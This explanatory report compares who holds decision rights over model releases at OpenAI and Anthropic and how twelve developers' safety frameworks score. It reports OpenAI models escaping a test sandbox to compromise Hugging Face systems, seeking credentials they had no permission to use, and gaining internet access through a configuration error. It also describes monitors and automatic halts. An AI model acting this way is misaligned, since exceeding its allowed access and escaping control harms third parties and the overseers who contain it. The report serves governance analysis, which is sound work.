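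The question is likely to come up again, because the framework applies to an updated model only if the model might reach a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A Safeguards Report describes the protections for a release and the evidence that they work. When OpenAI's staff write a broader report, fewer later updates go to the advisory group.

Different documents give the board committee different powers. The framework gives it access to information and leaves the power to reverse decisions to the full board. In September 2024, OpenAI had announced that the committee and the board together could delay a release until the company resolved safety concerns. In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a stronger condition, under which the committee, part of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation's board,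 can require extra safeguards and even halt a release that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow. Executives cannot remove this decision right by editing a policy. It concerns releases, so it may not extend to training runs or tests.

The committee also has to know in time to use its right to halt a release. Suppose the SAG recommends a month's delay on a Thursday and the chief executive approves the release for Monday. The framework promises the committee "visibility into processes", but nobody has an explicit duty to tell it that leadership has rejected a recommendation. OpenAI could require the SAG's chair to notify the committee the same day, and could hold the release until the committee's chair replies.

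The chief executive or the designee also decides on changes to the framework, after the SAG reviews them and makes a recommendation, as under the standard procedure. OpenAI may loosen its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to confirm the facts, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully and remain more protective than the competitor. The framework does not specify who makes that judgement, so presumably leadership does.

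### One release: GPT-6 Astra

Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of 2026, shows how far an outsider can follow a release through this procedure.

The review begins with automated tests. The SAG receives the results in a Capabilities Report and determines whether the model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The article attributes the finding to the company and does not mention the SAG.

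The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model classified as Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and tighter protection of the model's files. It called the assessment preliminary and stressed that it had not classified Astra as Critical.

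That reading is defensible, because under another passage OpenAI needs only additional safeguards when it forecasts that a model will reach Critical. But in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, OpenAI describes a more cautious practice, in which it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Applying that practice to Astra would have triggered the halt in August. OpenAI has not identified who chose the narrower reading.

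In early September OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level, and began a limited release two days later. *Path to Astra*, a post by OpenAI, explains the steps between the rating and the release. Somebody must have concluded before the release that the safeguards were good enough for a Critical model. The framework splits that judgement between the SAG, which assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, and leadership, which accepts whatever risk remains.

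OpenAI promises to keep, internally, the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report and a record of the SAG's decisions and reasoning. For a major release, it also promises to publish the scope of testing, the results and its reasons for going ahead. It does not promise to publish what the SAG recommended or whether the chief executive followed the advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group ever changed a decision.

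Any employee may request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, and compare it with what the company did. Few of the organisations in the earlier cases offer their staff anything similar. However, the framework does not require the chief executive to give the SAG a written explanation for departing from its advice.

### An incident during a test

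The incident that did most to change OpenAI's rules did not involve Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the models gained internet access, exploited vulnerabilities and reached limited private data.

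The April 2025 framework does not appear to give anyone the power to refuse that evaluation. The SAG's duties concern deployments, including important AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally, but a test in an isolated environment is not a deployment in any ordinary sense. OpenAI may bring a model under the framework earlier if it expects severe risk during development, and Critical models need protection throughout development. A test of a model below the Critical level had no named approver.

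OpenAI had anticipated the technical danger. It warned in the framework that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might get past sandboxing, the isolation of a program from other systems, and so undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. The matching safeguards apply to release and to "large-scale internal deployment", but the break-in happened during testing.

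There was also no public timetable for reporting such events. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In some of them, models had uploaded files to public websites or sought credentials that they had no permission to use. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents resulted from both missing security controls and models advancing faster than the company expected.

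California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, describing the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In the complaint, he blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety and accountability. No court has yet tested these allegations. A trial could reveal internal records of who approved which tests.

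### The preparedness team

Shortly after the break-in, OpenAI changed who prepares the evidence the SAG relies on. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams took over that work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, and the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

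OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team". A spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin points out that both sides describe much the same arrangement, so the disagreement is largely about whether three leads under one head of safety still count as a team.

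A written record could narrow the dispute. The May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* lists a Head of Preparedness, separately from the Head of Safety Systems, among those who may propose changes to it. OpenAI could publish the name and reporting line of the Head of Preparedness if the post still exists; otherwise, the document is out of date. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that, according to the Financial Times, the safety leader Johannes Heidecke and two other senior figures concerned with ethics and the long-term future had recently left. After such departures, people should not have to rely on press statements to work out who holds which duty.

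No formal decision right changed in July, since the framework gives the preparedness team none. The change affects who sees all the risks together. The danger at Hugging Face came from hacking skill combined with the ability to act alone, and a lead for cyber risk may well see only the hacking skill. With owners divided by subject, Jain and the SAG have to notice such combinations. The SAG relies on the leads' reports, so it could easily miss a risk that appears in none of them.

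### The framework and the November text

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, parts of which date from 2023. OpenAI had already written in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any large run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally this documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. OpenAI called them an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify them. It did not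 settle who would approve a safety case.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes safety cases as already introduced. Its main change to decision-making is to divide a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. In the April 2025 framework, the main checkpoint was release. Now a model needs a review before OpenAI's employees use it for practical work, which matters because some models can do harm before customers use them.

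The post is much less exact about who conducts the reviews. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. Under the 2025 framework the SAG reviews every covered release, so "may" looks like a weaker commitment. The word could instead refer to the new reviews at earlier stages, with the SAG still required to review releases. The post describes what staff do but does not amend the framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten framework by late November, and until it does, the 2025 version governs who signs.

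| Decision | April 2025 framework | After the texts of autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is this model covered? | The SAG makes the "final determination"; leadership makes "all final decisions" | No announced change |
| Run a risky test | No named holder | Training without live internet access; no named person who may grant an exception |
| Let employees use a new model | The SAG reviews important internal agents; leadership decides | Safety review required; reviewer not named |
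| Release a model | The SAG recommends; leadership decides; the board may reverse | Safety review required; the post does not name the final decision-maker |
| Publish an incident | Not covered | Safety and alignment teams; disputes go to the SAG |

The last row contains the most definite new right. In the other rows, OpenAI added conditions that a model must meet but did not state who judges whether it has met them.

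Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, while the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the Foundation in the United States. Both bodies see material changes to the framework. Its threshold of harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, is lower than the Preparedness Framework's, so the Irish directors may have to consider risks that the Preparedness Framework does not track. For details of deployment governance, OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework, which does not mention the Irish board. If the Irish directors thought a model too dangerous for Europe and the chief executive disagreed, neither document would settle whose view prevailed.

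### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI stopped or delayed work at least five times between July and November 2026. It lost time in a competitive market by doing so, so these decisions are the best available test of whether its safety process can stop work.

| What OpenAI stopped | When | Reason given | Relevant rule in the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some workloads that could run code or reach the internet | After the July incident | Hugging Face | None that names a decision-maker |
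| Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August | Possible Critical cyber level | Safeguards during development |
| Two weeks of reinforcement learning for deployment, and the largest planned run | Announced 18 August | Tighter standards for more capable models | Possibly the same |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access | None that names a decision-maker |
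| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Autumn | More time needed to meet safety standards | Leadership decides on release |

The first three rows draw on Maundrill's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026) and The Free Press Journal. The last two draw on EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). These accounts attribute the decisions to "OpenAI" or "the company", and OpenAI's November post uses "we". None of these sources shows whether Altman, another executive, the SAG or the board committee gave any of the orders.

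Amelia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, came closest to giving an explanation. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, she says that under the August pause staff may not continue a training run until it meets the new requirements, however long that takes. This condition is harder to negotiate away than a fixed date. It also requires an official to certify that a run has met the requirements, which effectively gives that official the right to restart it. The framework does not assign that job.

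The GPT-6.1 case matters most for accountability because OpenAI has not made clear who held the model back. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Under the framework, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to withhold a model. The Safety and Security Committee could also have halted the release under the condition agreed with the attorneys general. If the chief executive withheld the model, the same person can release it later, but if the committee halted it, OpenAI cannot release it until the committee is satisfied. The framework requires OpenAI to publish its reasons for releasing a model, but not for withholding one.

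OpenAI's software can now stop some work automatically. According to EconoTimes, a monitoring system alerts security staff and pauses the work if a research model reaches the internet. Another system, Control Room, can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job, and the most capable research models also stop if Control Room itself fails. Automatic stops don't depend on settling who has the authority to act, at least in the cases their designers anticipated.

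Other cases still depend on people. In August OpenAI expected its monitors to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, Maundrill reports. If an alert took the full 30 minutes and the stop took 35 seconds, the delay would be just over half an hour, plus the time it took to find someone willing to give the order. The 2025 framework has a fast track for emergencies, in which the SAG processes a report urgently and its chair coordinates with leadership. That works for questions that can wait a few hours. For anything more urgent, OpenAI needs a list of staff who may halt a job on their own authority and a promise not to punish mistaken halts made in good faith. It may already have such a list internally.

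### Who may raise a concern, and with whom

Under the framework, any employee can report a suspected violation through OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, and the company commits to investigating. In September 2026 it added a separate procedure for publishing incidents. Any employee may flag a case to the safety and alignment teams, who assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI intends to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually those involving other companies, take longer.

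Fried and Sabin report that employees could escalate a case to senior leadership if reviewers overruled them. By November, according to EconoTimes, disagreements went to the SAG. This change may add little independence, because leadership appoints the group, and on releases the group can only recommend. If the same limit applies to disclosure, executives still make the final decision, and they have the most to lose from bad publicity. OpenAI could fix this by stating that the SAG's vote to publish is final, subject only to legal duties of secrecy.

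Neither procedure settles what employees may tell outside safety organisations, which was the central question in a dispute in October. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. Korbak had been its technical contact with METR, a research organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face incident. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company told him, only verbally, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real cause was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

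On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the SAG and a Mission Advisory Council, which neither of OpenAI's two frameworks mentions. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they maintain that they stayed within the mandates of their jobs and that policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". Balesni had coordinated his outside work with board members and senior executives, they write, and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, they write, she reported it within minutes.

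OpenAI's research leaders rejected this account the next day. In a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. They said the decisions were not about raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that, but declined to give details of employment matters. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also told Fortune of a pattern of misconduct, without linking the dismissals to METR. That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard.

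Outsiders cannot judge who is right because OpenAI has kept its evidence private, but the public disagreement depends partly on documents. If OpenAI had a written rule on sharing information with METR when Korbak did so, it could show the rule and its date without revealing anything about the individuals. If the rule came later, or existed only as custom, it would be wrong to call it "clear". A written statement of reasons to each researcher would have settled what OpenAI told them. The letter similarly asks for a clear account of how remaining employees may work with outside safety organisations.

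The company has since put part of that relationship into contracts, signing agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It also presents these agreements as meeting its commitments under a White House accord. ITPro reports that the assessors will have access to unreleased models, source code, monitoring systems and the responsible researchers, as each evaluation requires.

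The terms are stricter on what the assessors may publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's description of its agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information that rests on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. So an employee can now warn an assessor through an approved channel, but if the assessor cannot confirm the warning independently and OpenAI will not attest to it, the public may learn only that OpenAI refused to attest to something.

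## Anthropic: the responsible scaling officer, the board and the trust

OpenAI leaves the final decision on a release to its chief executive or a designee, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks for two signatures and reserves a few decisions for its board of directors and an outside trust. The rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a frontier safety framework that took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest version. It covers only catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons, sabotages its developer's work, or dramatically speeds up AI research.

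### Who approves and who is only told

The Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and whose main power is to choose directors. The table shows how the officer and the trust share decisions with the chief executive and the board. A dash means the policy gives that person or body no role.

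| Decision | Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a Risk Report and the plans that rest on it | Approves | Approves | Informed afterwards | Informed afterwards |
| Approve a Risk Report that leans heavily on the danger of rivals' models | Approves | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Approve a particular development or release decision | Approves | – | – | – |
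| Interpret the policy | Decides | – | – | – |
| Amend the policy | Proposes | Proposes | Approves | Consulted |
| Choose outside reviewers for a Risk Report | – | – | Consulted | Approves |
| Demand an outside review | – | – | – | May demand one |

Anthropic makes most decisions using its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report assesses the dangers of every publicly available model and some that only staff use, and explains whether the benefits justify the dangers. Internal specialists draft it and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and which plans may go ahead. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the trust. OpenAI's framework contains no such explicit duty, so Anthropic's directors should be better informed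 than OpenAI's, though only after the approval.

Two people must approve each report, which breaks the rule that a decision should have one accountable holder. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them, though a refusal by either should block the report. It also has no rule on who appoints the officer, who may dismiss them or whom they report to. If the chief executive can replace the officer, the chief executive could get around the officer's refusal. The IIA wants the board to hire and dismiss the chief auditor, and the same rule would suit this post.

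The board and the trust must approve a report only when *marginal risk* plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Suppose a draft report finds that a model could help a small team to build a weapon. If the drafters conclude that safeguards keep the risk low, two people approve the report. If they conclude that the risk is high but rival models are no safer, the board and the trust must approve it too. Executives in a hurry therefore have a reason to prefer the first conclusion, and under the policy nobody outside management is assigned to check which argument a report depends on.

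The timetable is another weak point. If Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in August and finishes a much stronger model in October, it must publish an analysis of that model on release, and the officer must approve the release. But the board and the trust approve Risk Reports, not individual releases, and the next report may not appear until February. The trust would probably learn of the model in its regular briefings, where it has no vote.

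### Choosing directors

The trust's role in Risk Reports comes from the policy, which the board can amend after consulting the trust. The trust's power over the board has a firmer basis in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that sets out the company's shares and voting rights. The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets the trustees vote for directors but gives them no profits, and they cannot sell it.

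By October 2026 the trust had chosen three of the serving directors: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counts seven board seats, four of which the trust fills, and one of those four was vacant. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected. The trust had the power to elect a majority, but while the seat was empty its directors could at most tie three against three, and the chief executive breaks ties.

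Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing describes a slightly different board. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei will sit on that committee. Without the committee's consent, the trust can fill only three of the seven seats. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so these rules are presumably now in force.

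The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It can only elect and remove directors, who would have to outvote their colleagues to do so. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he regards as a good governance body but not a safety body. The Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs became a trustee in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders cannot check how the trust could be dissolved.

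Anthropic's trust helps to choose the company's directors, but it rules on a particular model only in the marginal-risk case. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has no say in who directs Meta, but the company has undertaken to carry out its rulings on individual posts unless the law forbids it. Outsiders can judge the Oversight Board by its public decisions, whereas the trust could be very influential or barely active without leaving much public evidence either way.

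Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL. The July policy assigns its approvals to the board as a whole and does not mention the committee. The committee's charter would have to specify whether its two members can approve a Risk Report on behalf of the seven-member board.

### What changed in February 2026

The first version of the policy, from 2023, contained a commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI policy research centre, describes this as a promise to stop development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The rule was never quite an automatic halt. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could use interim measures to reduce the risk while it finished the required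 safeguards. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic had amended it four times by July.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Anthropic would not train or deploy the model | Anthropic must delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Standard of safety | AI Safety Levels with required safeguards | A "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
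| Reports | Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports | Risk Reports on several models together, with extra analyses of single models |
| Timing | An assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of other improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Plans | No equivalent document | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals |
| Outside opinion | Expert input on assessments | Outside reviewers who publish their comments, compulsory in some cases |
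| The trust | Consulted on changes to the policy | Also approves reviewers, may demand a review and approves reports that rest on marginal risk |

The rewrite kept the officer's post, the internal criticism of assessments and the anonymous reporting channel. The largest change concerns the pause, with two situations now requiring a delay. In the first, Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model that could fully replace its researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

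Suppose three companies are about to reach this level and one of them is careless. The first rule does not apply because Anthropic has no lead, and the second does not apply because one competitor cannot show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay, though this is arguably the most dangerous of these situations. If it goes ahead on the ground that its rivals would do so anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report. For this case, the rewrite replaced a requirement for safeguards with this approval requirement.

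Anthropic remains free to pause at any time and promises to strongly consider pausing. It added a sentence saying so in April, after readers found the February text unclear.

The roadmap is an even weaker commitment, since Anthropic calls its contents public goals and grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that matched or beat the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, based on a test it designed, ran and graded itself.

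### How anyone checks compliance

The first check comes from staff, who can report a suspected breach of the policy, by name or anonymously, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. Anthropic must investigate, keep a record and give the board a quarterly account of all reports, including those it could not confirm. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly but may choose whether to tell the public. A report about the officer's conduct must go to at least one board member. The lack of a matching clause for reports about the chief executive, who signs the same approvals as the officer, looks like an oversight.

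The Risk Report is a second check. In each one, Anthropic must disclose notable departures from the practices it described earlier and discuss any decisions since the last report to let staff use a dangerous new model. This makes the report close to a decision record, although internal criticism goes to the board and the trust, and not necessarily to the public. At least 200 employees must receive the full text, so somebody who knows the facts can notice an omission. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, list a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment. This may catch errors of reasoning, but it is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

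About once a year, Anthropic must also commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer examines procedure, not outcomes, so could confirm that the right people signed a report without assessing whether their decision to sign was sound.

Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a report's substance whenever the trust asks for one, though that review may be private. Otherwise it must do so only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can decide that the second condition is met. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks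 them to publish their comments within 30 days, so the comments may come after the decision. The policy allows for an earlier review in future.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, states that Anthropic activated part of the policy just before its listing. If that part was the threshold for automated AI research, the first condition is now met, and any heavily redacted report needs an outside reviewer.

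### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. A month later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. The company wants evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it does, because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety.

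CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but may require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the removed material.

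Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the first need its approval to publish. The biosecurity group SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the second tier see more and may publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR is in the third tier.

The terms seem to have improved under pressure. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had each sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. Experts also worry about the companies choosing their own evaluators. The trust's right to approve reviewers partly addresses this concern for Risk Reports, but the July policy does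 not mention embedded evaluators, so it is unclear whether the trust had to approve METR's team.

Embedded evaluators also have no decision right. If METR's staff found a serious fault just before a release, they could tell Anthropic and later publish it, but they could not stop the release. They are useful because they make a bad decision harder to hide. Even this depends on contracts and on the chief executive's commitment, which the board could presumably end without amending the policy. If the arrangement were written into the policy, ending it would at least require a board decision and consultation with the trust.

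### Four admitted departures

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found a few cases in which it had not met the full letter of its rules. Its policy page, last updated by Anthropic (2026) in May, still lists them:

| Departure | How Anthropic handled it |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | Clarified the interval and extended it to six months |
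| It replaced the tests of models' ability to act alone without amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required | Removed the ambiguity |
| Some tests omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model | Disclosed this in an internal report and began to track such gaps |
| Tests in one field were not designed to show a required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale | Relied on rough predictions and noted in the new policy that precise ones were not yet possible |

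Anthropic judged that none of these departures posed more than minimal risk, which is plausible, particularly for the three-day delay. The third is the most worrying, because a test that fails to draw out a model's abilities can make a dangerous model look safe. The company concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed or clarified the rule. Each change has a reasonable explanation, such as giving staff time to test properly. But Anthropic itself identified the departures, judged how serious they were and rewrote the rules, and it didn't need any outsider to agree at any stage. Its admission is still better than what most of the organisations in the earlier cases have published about themselves.

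### Whether Anthropic's own policy binds it

Under the February rewrite of its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company broke promises people had relied on and made later promises by any AI company harder to trust. He credits the company for announcing the change before acting on it. Holden Karnofsky, who pressed for the change from within Anthropic, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

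Anthropic writes its own scaling policy and can change the thresholds in it. The old policy required a written case on the risks of misaligned models once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy. The current policy sets a much higher threshold for automated research, and Anthropic revised that threshold's wording in April and July. However, Anthropic had already promised reports on sabotage risk for every frontier model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5, and Risk Reports must now cover that risk.

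Anthropic replies that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues in the policy that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It also says that it always meant the policy to be a living document, and that it records every change and publishes each new version by the day it takes effect.

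This is a respectable argument for changing the promise, but accepting it means conceding the critics' point. A commitment that stops applying when competition makes it hard to keep does not bind in the situation people wanted it for. Mowshowitz's strongest claim is that an employee who joined because of the pause commitment, or a legislator who thought voluntary pledges would suffice, cannot take back a decision based on the old text.

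The policy binds the officer and the chief executive, who cannot amend it without the board. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive or a designee decides on changes to the framework. Anthropic's board has used its power both to strengthen checks and to loosen them. In April it let the trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it cut the required audience for full Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, partly because the company was growing. The directors are bound only by company law and by whoever can replace them. Anthropic could constrain them further by requiring the trust's approval, not just its advice, for any amendment that weakens a safeguard or a check.

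In November, Anthropic postponed the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next model from that month to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei described the six-week delay as proactive and not a response to an incident. The delay weakens the claim that one company cannot slow down alone, though it is far shorter than the pause that the original commitment might have required.

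Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes these steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. Until then, the people who ordered the delay also decide when to resume. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, he does not consider voluntary commitments sufficient, so he also wants regulators to be able to stop the training or deployment of an unsafe model.

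## Twelve developers compared, with Google DeepMind in detail

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish who signs off on a release, though each leaves it unclear who makes some decisions. Most other developers publish less. The fullest comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, since revised), which scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk.

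At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish such frameworks. The twelve that did are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised but not published. Alibaba and DeepSeek had done neither, so even the lowest-ranked company had done more than some of its rivals.

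### How the scoring worked

The researchers based their 65 criteria on a risk management framework that several of them had helped to write, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each group counts for a quarter of the overall score.

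Every criterion has a checklist, and a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on it. A score of 0% means the text does not mention the subject, 10% means a bare mention, and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. A framework scores lower for saying the company "may" do something than for saying it "will".

One researcher scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers published the resulting 780 judgements with their reasoning and supporting quotations, so readers can check them. They disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 came second on governance, so its scores deserve a closer look than most.

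Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median company scored 20%. Most companies could therefore improve their governance text a great deal by copying their competitors' provisions.

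### Who decides and who checks

The governance criteria cover most of the roles in the earlier cases:

| What the researchers looked for | Highest scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Named owners for risks | Microsoft 75%; Anthropic and Nvidia 50% | Nine companies at 25% or below |
| A management committee for risk | G42 90%; Meta 25% | Median 0% |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%; Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25% | Eight companies at 0% |
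| An advisory committee | OpenAI 90%; Meta and Naver 25% | Anthropic 10% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50%; Anthropic and G42 25% | Google DeepMind and xAI 10%; seven companies at 0% |
| External audit | G42 90%; Anthropic 75%; OpenAI 50% | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI 10% |
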